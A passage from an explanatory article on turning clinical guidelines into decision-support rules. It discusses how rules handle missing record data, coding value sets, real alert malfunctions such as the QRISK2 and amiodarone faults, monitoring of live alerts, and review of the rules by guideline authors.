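| Back pain, no cancer | Covered | Advice | Advice |
| Back pain and an unrelated cancer | Covered | No advice | Advice with a warning |
| Pain that the cancer causes | Not covered | No advice | Advice with a warning |

The first version was wrong for everyone in the middle row. The revision corrects this, but it also produces advice for the patients in the bottom row, to whom the guideline doesn't apply. That is also an error under the strict definition of a faithful encoding. The revision is still better, because a doctor who reads the warning can usually find out the cause of the pain by asking. However, it adds a message for every patient with cancer, including those whose doctor established the cause long ago.

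The same team chose the broader exception for allergies. The Veterans Affairs record system does not distinguish allergies from adverse drug reactions, so the software treats every entry as an allergy. A man who once felt sick on morphine therefore counts as allergic to it. The narrower reading would be more dangerous in this case, since it could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug to someone with a true allergy. The team explained the definition to clinicians in training sessions, which helps only those who attended and remember the definition.

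### A record that never mentions jaundice

Every exception contains a "not", and software must decide what "not" means when the record has no entry either way. NICE's guideline on diagnosing pancreatic cancer recommends a pancreatic protocol CT scan (a CT scan timed to show the pancreas clearly) for people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. Gupta and colleagues write the recommendation in answer set programming, a rule language in which ":-" means "if":

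```
offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :-
    have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
    not have("jaundice").
```

Suppose a patient's scan shows an abnormality and the record doesn't mention jaundice. Closed-world reasoning, which answer set programming uses, treats anything missing from the record as false, so the software concludes that the patient has no jaundice and recommends the scan. Open-world reasoning treats missing information as unknown, so the second condition, that the patient has no jaundice, remains unproved and the rule doesn't fire.

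| What the record contains about jaundice | Closed-world | Open-world |
|---|---|---|
| "Jaundice" | Rule doesn't fire | Rule doesn't fire |
| "No jaundice" | Rule fires | Rule fires |
| Nothing | Rule fires | Rule doesn't fire |

The two approaches differ only in the last row, but that row applies to many real records because clinicians write down the findings that are present far more often than those that are absent.

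Which approach is nearer the truth depends on how reliably clinicians record the finding. Let j be the share of such patients who have jaundice, and r the chance that the record mentions jaundice if the patient has it. If clinicians never write "no jaundice", the chance that a patient with a silent record has jaundice is

P(jaundice | silence) = j(1 − r) / ( j(1 − r) + (1 − j) )

Suppose that 30% of these patients have jaundice. If clinicians record it 95% of the time, only 2% of patients whose records don't mention it have it, and closed-world reasoning is nearly always right. If they record it half the time, 18% of patients whose records don't mention it have it. These inputs are illustrative, but an encoder could estimate the real ones by comparing a sample of records with the clinicians' letters.

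Test cases can hide the problem of missing information. Oncologists wrote the twenty patient descriptions on which Gupta and colleagues tested their rules. The first is a man of 63 with abdominal pain, diabetes and a mass in the pancreas. The description doesn't mention jaundice, yet the expected answers include the rule for people without jaundice. That is reasonable here, because an oncologist describing this patient would have mentioned jaundice. A general practice record might not mention it even if the patient had it, and Gupta and colleagues warn that missing entries in real records don't imply the absence of a condition. They want clinicians to check that the data distinguish what is absent from what is unknown.

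In this example the error would do limited harm. If the man did have obstructive jaundice, NICE would still recommend the same scan, and the closed-world software would leave out only the instruction to do it before draining the bile duct. The same assumption about a drug allergy or kidney failure could do much more harm.

### Why SWRL has no "not recorded"

The "not" in the rule above is negation as failure: "not P" succeeds whenever the software fails to prove P. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County illustrate it with a rule that counts a person as unmarried if nothing shows that the person is married. Classical negation is stricter because it requires grounds for believing that P is false.

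Standard SWRL lacks negation as failure because it shares the open-world, monotonic logic of OWL, the main language for writing ontologies. In this logic, adding a fact can't invalidate a conclusion. A conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules only if it holds in every situation where they are all true. A new fact can only rule out some of those situations, and the conclusion still holds in the rest.

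In monotonic reasoning, new data never invalidate an earlier conclusion. This suits data from many incomplete sources but not exceptions, which have to withdraw advice. Negation as failure allows advice to be withdrawn, so a language that uses it isn't monotonic. For example, a rule might recommend a scan for a pancreatic abnormality unless the patient has jaundice. On Monday the record contains only the abnormality, so the rule recommends the scan. On Thursday a GP enters "jaundice", and the recommendation no longer follows.

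Software can still drop old advice by deleting a fact the advice depends on and running the reasoner again. For example, if the advice depends on an explicit "no jaundice" entry, replacing that entry with "jaundice" removes the advice. Adding "jaundice" without deleting the old entry leaves the advice in place and makes the data contradictory.

Encoders have several ways round the restriction, each with a cost.

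**Recording absence as a fact.** As with the ultrasound fallback, the rule can look for a positive statement, here that the patient has no jaundice:

```
Patient(?p), hasFinding(?p, ?f), PancreaticAbnormality(?f),
jaundiceStatus(?p, "absent")
   → hasAdvice(?p, offerPancreaticProtocolCT)
```

El-Sappagh and colleagues do something similar in their diabetes ontology. To find patients without an earlier treatment plan, they look for the value "false" in a field for previous plans. Somebody has to supply that value and keep it up to date. A programmer may save effort by having the import software write "absent" whenever it finds no entry, but this brings back closed-world reasoning where a reviewer of the rules won't see it.

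A system can check for missing information with queries instead of rules. According to slides from the University of Göttingen, SPARQL, a query language for RDF data, is closed-world (it treats unrecorded facts as false), even though OWL reasoning is open-world (it treats them as unknown). A SPARQL query with the filter "NOT EXISTS" can therefore find patients with no entry for jaundice. ABiMed translates all its rules into SPARQL queries, so they can require a condition to be absent. If a system keeps most of its logic in SWRL and only the exceptions in queries, a reviewer has to read both to understand one recommendation. Any result that the system writes back into the ontology becomes an ordinary fact, which the reasoner won't withdraw when the patient's record changes.

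**Declaring a list complete.** The encoder can add a statement that the patient has no findings beyond those recorded. If jaundice isn't recorded, the reasoner can then conclude that it is absent. The statement is true only if somebody looked for jaundice, and the software has to replace it whenever a new finding is recorded.

**Using another rule language.** DAML describes negation as failure as an extension for suitably restricted SWRL rules on other rule systems, so the encoder gives up some of what SWRL can express. Answer set programming offers both kinds of negation, with a minus sign for classical negation, and can therefore separate all three states of the record:

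```
offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :-
    have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
    -have("jaundice").

ask("jaundice") :-
    have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
    not have("jaundice"),
    not -have("jaundice").
```

The first rule now requires an explicit statement that the patient has no jaundice. The second rule finds patients whose record doesn't say whether they have jaundice and makes the software ask. This logic is clear, but it requires someone to answer the software's question.

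### Three policies for missing data

Whatever language the encoder uses, the software needs a policy for facts that the record lacks. It can assume that the condition is absent, ask the clinician, or refuse to advise. For a patient with a pancreatic abnormality and no entry about jaundice, the policies give these results:

| Policy | If the patient has jaundice | If the patient has none |
|---|---|---|
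| Assume absent | Recommends the scan without the instruction to do it before drainage | Correct advice |
| Ask the clinician | Correct if the clinician answers, and answers correctly | Correct if the clinician answers, and answers correctly |
| Refuse to advise | No recommendation, with a notice that data are missing | No recommendation, with a notice that data are missing |

**Assuming absence** when information is missing requires no input from the clinician, so software often does this when nobody has chosen a policy. If a patient meets a required condition but the record omits it, the patient doesn't get the advice. For example, a 67-year-old woman with back pain and weight loss won't trigger the pancreatic alert if her GP never recorded the weight loss. If the record omits an exception, the patient gets advice that should have been withheld. Encoders who consider this closed-world reasoning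 cautious because it reduces alerts overlook the second kind of error.

**Asking the clinician** can supply information missing from the patient's record. ASTI uses dialog boxes to ask how well a treatment worked and whether the patient tolerated it, because French records usually lack these facts or hold them only as free text. It saves the answers so the doctor doesn't have to give them again, although an answer about tolerance from two years ago may no longer be right.

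ABiMed needs information on up to 73 clinical conditions to apply STOPP/START, and its pharmacists can't see the GP's record. In 2024, Lamy and colleagues shortened the list with a questionnaire that displays a condition only if the answer could still affect a rule. For the fibre rule, the software first checks the drug list. If the patient already takes fibre, it asks nothing. Otherwise it shows "constipation", then shows "diverticulosis" only if the pharmacist ticks "constipation". It asks about exceptions last, because most patients don't have most conditions and the rule has usually been ruled out by then.

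On records from 119 hospital patients aged 65 or over, the questionnaire displayed 19 to 34 conditions per patient, with an average of 25.5, about a third of the full list. The reduction was much larger for criteria on stopping drugs, since each of those applies only to patients taking a particular drug. Eight GPs and eight pharmacists who saw the software in group sessions found it easy to use. Their opinions don't show whether pharmacists would enter the right answers, and 25 questions is still a lot for one review.

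ABiMed displays each condition as a checkbox, and an empty checkbox is ambiguous in the same way as a record that doesn't mention the condition. The pharmacist may have asked about constipation and been told "no", or may not have asked. If the software treats both cases as "no", it is again assuming that an unrecorded condition is absent. Offering three options ("yes", "no" and "not known") would remove the ambiguity but require more clicks.

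**Refusing to advise** when data are missing avoids misleading clinicians with guesses. *Increasing Complexity in Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Lobach, Johns and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that does this, SAMI-L, which helps clinicians treat pain, fatigue, breathlessness, anxiety and depression in people with lung cancer. Its rules draw on more than 30 items of data. Each rule first checks that it has all the data it needs, and if anything is missing, the system reports that the data are insufficient. The drawback is that the patient loses advice that the guideline contains.

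SAMI-L could be strict because it collected fresh data before each visit. Patients reported their symptoms on a touchscreen in the waiting room, which took seven minutes on average, and research staff helped to enter drugs and laboratory values. With ordinary records, the same policy could leave the software able to give few recommendations. If a rule needed 30 items, each present in 95% of records, and the gaps were independent, all 30 would be present in 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of records. If each item were present in 99% of records, the figure would be 74%. It would also be higher if the rule needed fewer items or if the gaps tended to occur in the same patients.

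A strict refusal also withholds advice when the missing fact would not change it. The software can avoid this by running the rules once with the fact true and once with it false. If both runs give the same advice, it can display that advice, and otherwise it can ask for the fact. In the jaundice example, both runs may lead to the same scan, leaving only the question of whether the scan has to come before drainage. The number of runs doubles with each missing yes-or-no fact, so five missing facts need 32 runs. A computer can do this easily, but a clinician could not check that many combinations by hand.

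How a rule should handle missing information depends on the fact that is missing. A practice's own list of prescriptions is fairly complete, so it is usually safe to assume that a patient isn't taking a drug that isn't listed, except for medicines that patients buy themselves. Symptoms are recorded much less completely, so the same assumption is less safe. If an exception protects the patient from serious harm, as with an allergy, it is worth asking the clinician, even if the answer is nearly always "no". The encoder has to choose how to handle missing information for each condition, because otherwise the rule language's default will apply, and should record the choice in the log of decisions with the definitions and cut-offs.

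A test on complete records can't show whether the choices about handling missing information were good. Sesen and colleagues had almost 127,000 lung cancer records but evaluated their rules on only 4,020, all from patients with a plan for curative treatment and no missing data. This was a sensible way to compare the rules with doctors' decisions, but it doesn't show how the software would behave when a patient's record is incomplete.

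## Matching clinical terms to the codes in patient records

Guidelines use words such as "diabetes", while record systems store most diagnoses, drugs and test results as codes from standard lists. The encoder has to turn each word into a value set, the list of record codes that stand for it. The rule counts the condition as true if the record contains any code on that list, so it can miss a fact that the clinician entered under a different code.

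If the encoder includes only the codes for type 2 diabetes, the usual type in people over 60, the pancreatic rule may miss some of the patients it is most important to find. Disease of the pancreas can itself cause diabetes, and a doctor may record that under a code for diabetes from another cause or of unspecified type. Searching the code list for the word "diabetes" returns too much, including codes for a family history of diabetes.

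### Which codes are available

How well a list of codes can match a clinical term depends on the coding system that the record uses. Delvaux, Vaes and colleagues (2020), in *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support*, took three recommendations on preventive care, picked out the 21 clinical concepts in them and tried to build a value set for each concept in five coding systems. Ten of the concepts were diagnoses, and three systems covered these to very different degrees:

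| System | Diagnoses it could express | Codes per value set, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, a detailed terminology for clinical records | 9 of 10 | 11 (1–219) |
| ICD-10, the WHO's classification of diseases | 8 of 10 | 1 (1–3) |
| ICPC-2, a classification for primary care | 2 of 10 | 1.5 (1–2) |

An acute exacerbation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a sudden worsening of a long-term lung disease. Two ICD-10 codes together cover it. ICPC-2 has a code for COPD but none for an exacerbation, so a rule that runs on ICPC-2 records must either apply to everyone with COPD or rely on the clinician to confirm the exacerbation.

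SNOMED CT covers more than ICD-10 but takes more work to use. In ICD-10, related codes begin with the same characters, so an encoder can write "K29" followed by a wildcard to include all ten kinds of gastritis and duodenitis. SNOMED CT's identifiers don't show how concepts are related. Unless the software can follow the links between concepts, the encoder has to list every narrower code separately, and a single diagnosis needed 219 codes for this reason. If the software can follow the links, the two systems need similar numbers of codes.

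One researcher built all these value sets and nobody checked them, so the counts are rough. Delvaux and colleagues also examined 1,890 concepts in EBMeDS, a commercial decision support system. Of its 790 diagnoses, 94% had a list of ICD-10 codes and 11% had a list of SNOMED CT codes, though the publisher had only recently obtained a SNOMED CT licence. For test results, a Finnish national classification covered 85% of the concepts, and LOINC, the international system for laboratory tests, covered 37%. Some lists used codes that exist in only one vendor's record system. Somebody has to build and update a separate list for each additional system.

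### Lists that are too wide or too narrow

The effect of a wrong value set depends on where the rule uses it. A missing code has the same effect as wrongly assuming that a fact is absent, and an extra code has the same effect as wrongly assuming that it is present.

| | Value set defines a condition | Value set defines an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Too wide | False alert: blood tests for a patient who uses cyclosporine eye drops | Missed alert: no prompt about help with quitting for a smoker who uses varenicline nasal spray |
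| Too narrow | Missed alert: a rule about heparins leaves out the low-molecular-weight kind | False alert: a prompt to start a beta blocker in a patient who already takes a drug with that effect |

The examples in the top row come from *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022), which describes nine faults that arose because a rule ignored how the patient takes a drug. Cyclosporine taken by mouth or given into a vein prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, and doctors have to monitor its level in the blood. Cyclosporine eye drops treat dry eyes, and little of the drug reaches the blood. Drug databases give the drops, the capsules and the oral solution separate codes but link all three to one ingredient. One hospital's alert applied to anyone taking a drug with that ingredient, so it prompted doctors to check blood levels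 in people with dry eyes. Doctors overrode it with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", which led the hospital's team to the fault. The team then limited the rule to forms of the drug that reach the whole body.

Varenicline tablets, which US regulators approved in 2006, help people stop smoking. One organisation's alert fired for smokers who weren't taking a stop-smoking drug, and it identified those drugs by ingredient. This worked until 2021, when regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the value set automatically once it was in the drug database, and smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert. No doctor complained, because a missing alert left nothing on the screen to notice. One of the article's authors happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his organisation's value sets.

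Wright and colleagues recommend restricting a value set by route even when every existing form of the drug reaches the whole body, since a new form may appear later. They also suggest searching for value sets that mix whole-body and local forms of one drug, which in their experience are often wrong. Applying one route setting to all drugs can cause errors too. One organisation had turned off duplicate-drug alerts for any two drugs with different routes. This makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also hid the alert for patients on both an oral and an injected anticoagulant.

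*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical case adapted from a real US report. A drug database puts alpha blockers, beta blockers and drugs with both effects into three separate groups. The software engineer assumes that the combined drugs also appear in the other two groups, and nobody tests the alert. After a heart attack, a patient already taking a combined drug gets a second beta blocker and dies. The engineer's assumption is easy to make because a pharmacist would call the combined drug a beta blocker.

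### Forty STOPP criteria in Canadian general practice

A correct value set helps only if clinicians enter codes. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* (Price, Davies and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of alerts based on 40 of the STOPP criteria for drugs to avoid in older people. Eight practices in British Columbia, with 28 doctors, took part, and half the practices were randomly assigned to get the alerts for 16 weeks.

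The team chose from criteria that appeared in both the first version of STOPP, which had 65, and the second. It had to leave out criteria that depended on a dose threshold or on how long a patient had taken a drug across several prescriptions, because either the alert software or the queries that measured the results couldn't handle them. It also left out criteria that needed data the alert software couldn't access. STOPP came without record codes, so the team drew up its own. A panel of experts later drew up codes for the whole checklist.

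The alerts made no measurable difference. The share of prescriptions that the criteria flagged went from 4.0% to 4.1% in the practices with alerts and from 2.6% to 2.7% in the others. Price and colleagues had expected about 20%, based on earlier studies, and they attribute the shortfall mainly to the records. About a fifth of current prescriptions were entered as free text. In the practices with alerts, only 23% of patients taking levothyroxine, the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid, had that diagnosis on their coded problem list, and only 8% of those on gout drugs had gout on theirs. If a rule needs both a coded drug and a coded diagnosis, and 82% of the drugs and 23% of the diagnoses have codes, it will find about 19% of the patients it should.

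These checks covered adults of all ages, and records for older patients may be fuller. The comparison with 20% is also uncertain. Before the trial, the practices that later got alerts had 742 flagged prescriptions among 3,556 eligible patients, or about 21 per 100 patients. If the earlier studies counted patients instead of prescriptions, the rate may not have been low.

The trial also couldn't show how many patients the rules missed, because Price and colleagues generated the alerts and the queries that counted inappropriate prescriptions from the same logic files. This kept the two consistent, but a patient whose diagnosis was only in free text produced neither an alert nor an entry in the count. The trial was small, with eight practices instead of the planned 24, and the alerts appeared near the bottom of the main chart, away from the prescribing screen. Any of these limitations could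 explain the lack of effect.

### Rules that go wrong after release

A rule that is faithful when it goes live can become unfaithful later if either the software's output R(p) or the guideline's intended advice G(p) changes. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes 68 faults from 14 US sites, including the heparin example above. Of these, 37 were present from the first day and 31 began later. In ten cases, somebody had added a new code without updating the rules that needed it. For example, a laboratory changed the code for its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", and an alert then recommended the test for patients who had just had it. In another case, an engineer corrected a value set for one rule and broke a second rule that shared it.

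An earlier study, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in more detail:

| Alert | What went wrong | How people noticed | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | The alert failed in a demonstration | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missed alerts |
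| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions, apparently by accident | Researchers plotted how often all 201 alerts fired | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts |
| All reminders | An upgrade changed how the code handled variables | Users reported it at once | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | A separate drug classification service reported that no drugs were in the class | Users reported it almost at once | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

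The team estimated each fault's effect by fitting a trend to the days when the alert worked normally and comparing that trend with the actual count. The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was far smaller than the alert totals. The two faults that silenced alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks. Extra alerts were hard to overlook, as when a mammogram was suggested for a healthy two-month-old boy.

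The amiodarone fault was especially hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. Because the rule applied only after a year of treatment, the number of alerts did not change in the first year. It then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped the drug and new patients started it.

The lead alert failed because its two new conditions, on sex and smoking status, had no value to match and were always false. Staff were supposed to log every edit in a separate database, but it had no entry for adding these conditions or later removing them. The automatic audit log was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been. A log of encoding decisions is therefore reliable only if somebody regularly compares it with the rules that are running.

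Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such fault and 19 saw them at least once a year. Changed codes or data fields had contributed to faults at 18 sites, as had upgrades of the record system. No respondent was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The survey shows that the problem extends beyond Boston, but not how common it is, because people who had seen faults may have been more likely to reply.

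QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and English GPs use the score to decide whom to offer statins. The equation takes its inputs from coded records, so it needs value sets just as a rule does. The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practice. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that further errors arose in matching Read 2 codes, which QRISK2 used, to CTV3 codes, which SystmOne used. The errors affected about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices.

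*In full*, the GP magazine Pulse's reprint of NHS England's letter to practices, dates the discovery to April 2016 and states that scores since 2009 might be wrong, so the fault had lasted up to seven years. NHS England does not explain how TPP found it. The calculator went wrong only when it filled in the answers from the patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. A GP who cleared the form and typed in the facts got a correct score, so testing the equation by hand would not have revealed the fault.

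The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, told TPP to disable the tool, and TPP released a corrected version in June. MHRA (2016) confirmed that scores could have been too high or too low and judged the overall risk to patients low. Most errors were small, and the main danger was to patients whose scores had fallen on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. GPs then had to review these patients without knowing exactly how the fault had changed their scores. The corrected score used current data, so a rise from 9% to 12% could come from the coding error or from the patient getting older. Statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, and nobody could calculate what their scores would have been without the drug.

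**When the guideline changes.** Rules can also go out of date, as with NICE's myeloma recommendation. The second version of STOPP appeared shortly before the Canadian trial began, and the team removed the rules that the new version had dropped. A practice that had installed the alerts a year earlier would have kept those rules until somebody removed them. Changed cut-offs cause the same problem, as when NICE halved the risk score for offering statins in 2014. Users see no difference, because the alert fires as often as before. Prictor argues that developers should let clinicians see the source of each piece of advice and the date of its last update. This helps a GP who already suspects a problem, but the developer still needs somebody to watch for new versions of every guideline the software uses.

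### Monitoring live alerts

Users reported 37 of the 68 faults in the 2017 collection. Reviews of how often alerts fired found 17, and five each came to light through testing and through comments left when overriding alerts. False alerts outnumbered missed ones by 33 to 18, though the true proportion of missed alerts is probably higher because they are harder to notice.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, used firing histories to look for faults in 226 live alerts at an Oregon hospital. A reviewer examined graphs covering five years and picked out 21 alerts with unusual patterns. Four were faults, eight had explanations other than a fault, and the team couldn't classify the other nine. Neither staff nor users had noticed any of the four before the review. In one, an alert about the anticoagulant enoxaparin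 depended on a dummy drug record that sent doctors to an order form. When pharmacy staff added the real drug record to the list during routine maintenance, doctors began to choose it, and the alert went from firing 60–100 times a month to fewer than ten. In another, staff forgot for two winters to switch a flu vaccination alert back on.

The team also tried control charts, which flag unusual counts automatically. If an alert fires c̄ times in an average month and the count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about √c̄, and the chart flags any month outside

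c̄ ± 3√c̄

For an alert that normally fires 200 times a month, the control chart's limits are about 158 and 242, so a sudden doubling would stand out in the first month. An alert that fires three times a month has a lower limit below zero, so the chart can't flag a month with no alerts. A further test, which flags eight months in a row below average, would detect that the alert had stopped only after eight months. A pancreatic cancer alert in a single practice might well be that rare, so pooling counts across many practices would make a fault much easier to see.

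Control charts suited 154 of the 226 alerts. Among these, they detected 18 of the 19 unusual patterns that the reviewer had found, but they also flagged 44 alerts that the reviewer considered normal, so someone would have to investigate more than two normal alerts for every unusual one. The 95% detection rate measures agreement with a single reviewer, and many of the patterns that reviewer found suspicious proved harmless.

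A newer method starts from the alerts that clinicians ignore. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) applied it to about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic. They plotted how often staff overrode each alert from January to June 2023, then broke down the totals by hospital, department and type of user. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than thirty clinicians and technical staff reviewed these eleven alerts in a single session, and focus groups looked into one that the panel didn't recognise.

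That alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The hospital had ended universal masking around that time. Nurses at one site also considered the task outside their role, because the alert was originally meant to help infection control staff survey patients. The team recommended sending it silently to those staff instead. The method found this problem within months, but it counts only overrides, so it could not have found the amiodarone or varenicline faults.

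A rule that was wrong from the start also has no period of correct operation to compare with. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight faults in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, most often caused by mistakes in designing or building the rule. The team traced the causes mainly through doctors' feedback and chart review. Chart review takes much longer than counting alerts, but it can find patients who should have triggered the rule but didn't.

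## Review of the rules by clinicians and guideline authors

People who know the medicine can find a rule that was wrong from the start by reading it before release. Counting alerts can't reveal this kind of error. Few clinicians read code, and programmers would rarely notice a medical mistake, so somebody has to put the rules into a form that clinicians can judge and ask them questions they can answer.

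### What reviewers see and what they judge

Reviewers may see the code itself, a plain-language rendering of the code, or a rules document. A rules document is a plain-language statement of every encoded rule, which the encoders write so that clinicians can review it. For part of the pancreatic rule, the three might look like this:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `age(X), X>=60, have("weight loss")` | The reviewer has to learn the notation |
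| Rendering of the code | "at least 1 and at most 7 of" the findings | It is stilted, and a reviewer may skim it |
| Rules document | The patient is 60 or older and has a recorded weight loss | The code may do something else |

The code and the rendering come from Gupta and colleagues, and the line from a rules document is an invented example.

Trafton and colleagues wrote a document in "simple but highly-specified English" that set out the rules the developers intended to encode in ATHENA-Opioid Therapy. Reviewers who approved it were approving only the intended rules, so the team tested separately whether the program followed them. A pain nurse, a researcher in opioid pharmacology, a primary care physician and a psychiatrist compared the program's output for real patients with the patients' records and the guideline. They found numerous errors. Some important data never reached the program,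 and some miscoded concepts stopped a planned recommendation from appearing. Reviewers could not have found these errors by reading the rules document, which was correct on both points.

The question reviewers are asked matters as much as the form of the material they review. The opioid team asked whether each rule agreed with the guideline's intent, which only the guideline's authors can answer with any authority. Gupta and colleagues asked whether each rule captured the conditions and the recommendation in the published statement, which any clinician can answer by reading carefully. Where the text is vague, a rule can match it and still miss what the committee meant.

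### The authors of the opioid guideline

After about thirty meetings over nine months, the opioid team sent the rules document to three authors of the 2003 guideline. The authors marked each rule as either agreeing with the guideline's intent or incorrect, and commented wherever the document was unclear. The team redesigned the system, tested it again and sent the authors a revised document, which now included the exact wording that doctors would see on the screen.

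| Type of rule | Agreement, round one | Agreement, round two | Needed clarification, round one | Needed clarification, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients the system covers | 66% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| Starting doses | 93% | 43% | 7% | 64% |
| Adjusting the dose | 89% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Switching drugs | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Stopping treatment | 28% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Choice of drug | – | 100% | – | 0% |
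| Medical reasons for caution | 80% | 69% | 75% | 0% |
| Psychiatric reasons for caution | 94% | 89% | 30% | 15% |
| Psychosocial reasons for caution | 63% | 100% | 47% | 0% |

The redesign settled the most serious objections, but average agreement changed little. It went from 82% to 79% for all the drug recommendations together and from 84% to 86% for all the warnings.

In the first round, the guideline authors objected most to the rules on stopping treatment. The software firmly advised stopping opioids when the record showed a diagnosis of substance abuse or psychiatric illness, but the authors pointed out that a doctor first needs to know whether the diagnosis still applies. They also objected to excluding everyone with cancer. Their comments convinced the team that software couldn't decide from the record alone whether to raise, lower or stop a drug, so the redesign replaced the single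 recommendation with a list of options.

The new design gave the authors rules that were easier to approve. An author can approve "stop this patient's opioids" only if they believe the record contains enough to decide, whereas instructions on how to stop safely can be right for any patient. Part of the rise from 28% to 100% therefore came from rules that made weaker recommendations. That is a fair way to encode a guideline that leaves the decision to the doctor, but it also makes the software harder to fault, because a list of every option always includes the right one.

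Agreement with the starting-dose rules fell from 93% to 43%, mainly because of one comment. These percentages would fit a group of only about 14 rules, with agreement dropping from 13 to 6. Many short-acting opioids come in tablets that also contain acetaminophen (paracetamol) or an anti-inflammatory drug. One author worried that a patient already taking one of these added drugs, perhaps bought without a prescription, could overdose on it when the doctor prescribed the combined tablet. The guideline says only that the doctor should assess the patient's current medication before starting an opioid. The author wanted the software to mention the danger, and the comment counted against the many starting-dose rules that omitted it. A small change of wording fixed the whole group.

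The caution about combined tablets was missing from the guideline too, and none of the three authors had raised it in the first round, when 93% of these rules passed. The second round thus showed that this figure was too high. Trafton and colleagues suggest that the authors raised such points late because they began to look at details, and at how much each message mattered, only once the large errors were gone. One of them, for example, wanted a warning about personality disorders to apply only to certain types, such as antisocial and borderline.

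The rules on medical reasons for caution changed in a similar way. The guideline authors needed clarification on 75% of them in the first round and on none in the second, yet agreement fell from 80% to 69%. A reviewer can't properly disagree with a rule until it is clear, so in the first round some authors may have agreed out of politeness with rules they only half understood.

When the team discussed the remaining changes by telephone and email, the other authors did not find their colleagues' suggestions controversial, and all three approved the final version. They were not outside reviewers, since all three co-wrote the article that reports their approval. One also declared being on the speakers' bureau of a company that sells an opioid. The study did not compare this review with one by clinicians who had not written the guideline, so how much the authors' own knowledge added is unknown.

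Besides defining the software's limits at the start, Trafton and colleagues would ask the guideline authors to rank the recommendations by importance, because some disagreements had been about whether a correct but rarely useful message was worth a doctor's time. They would also show the exact wording from the start, since small changes to it could affect whether the authors agreed, and mark which messages appear on the main screen and which appear only after a click.

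### Agreeing on checklists for older people's drugs

A checklist is already divided into separate criteria, which seems to make it easier to review than a guideline. *Conversion of STOPP/START version 2 into coded algorithms for software implementation* (Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2019) describes how a multidisciplinary panel worked to turn the 114 STOPP/START criteria into rules. Over four rounds of consensus and validation, the panel linked each criterion to standard codes for diseases, drugs and laboratory tests. It agreed on all 34 START criteria and 76 of the 80 STOPP criteria, which resulted in 110 algorithms, written as decision tables. The team also ran the algorithms in a decision support system.

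The panel agreed on 110 of 114 criteria, which is high for a checklist with such unclear wording. When Sallevelt and colleagues rated the same checklist for clarity, only 17 criteria scored well on every part. The panel must therefore have supplied a good deal of meaning that the wording lacks. Its members could settle on a reading, but it may not be the one intended by the experts who wrote the checklist. The clarity ratings also suggest that such a panel has the most to argue about when deciding whether a criterion applies. The two appraisers agreed on only 76.3% of their ratings for the conditions under which a STOPP criterion applies, compared with 91.3% for what it tells the doctor to do.

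Huibers and colleagues expect users to change the codes and laboratory cut-offs to suit local guidelines, but later users have had to change more than that. *Potentially inappropriate prescribing in polymedicated older adults with atrial fibrillation and multimorbidity* applied the algorithms to Swedish national registers. The study needed several assumptions and adjustments, and the registers had the data for only 52 of the STOPP criteria and 20 of the START criteria. No vaccine criterion could run. The panel's approval doesn't cover such an adapted version, so somebody has to review it again.

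Freppel, Barbier and colleagues (2024), in *Translation of the REMEDI[e]S*, describe how clinical pharmacists at Lille University Hospital translated France's main list of drugs that may be unsuitable for older people. The pharmacists rewrote its 104 criteria in "seminatural language", which uses ordinary medical terms joined by AND, OR and WITHOUT. Three experts in programming alerts and three of the original list's developers then met three times. They defined the aim at the first meeting and validated the translations at the other two, covering about fifty rules at each.

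Besides checking the rules, the developers added an exception that the published criterion doesn't contain. The list discourages giving an older person two or more antiplatelet drugs, and the developers exempted anyone who has had an acute event in the past twelve months. The exception is sensible because doctors often prescribe two such drugs for a time after a heart attack, and software without it would annoy cardiologists. The developers deliberately left the definitions of some other terms open. For example, each hospital sets its own threshold for microalbuminuria (small amounts of protein in the urine), and the rules don't define "major depression" or "cognitive disorders".

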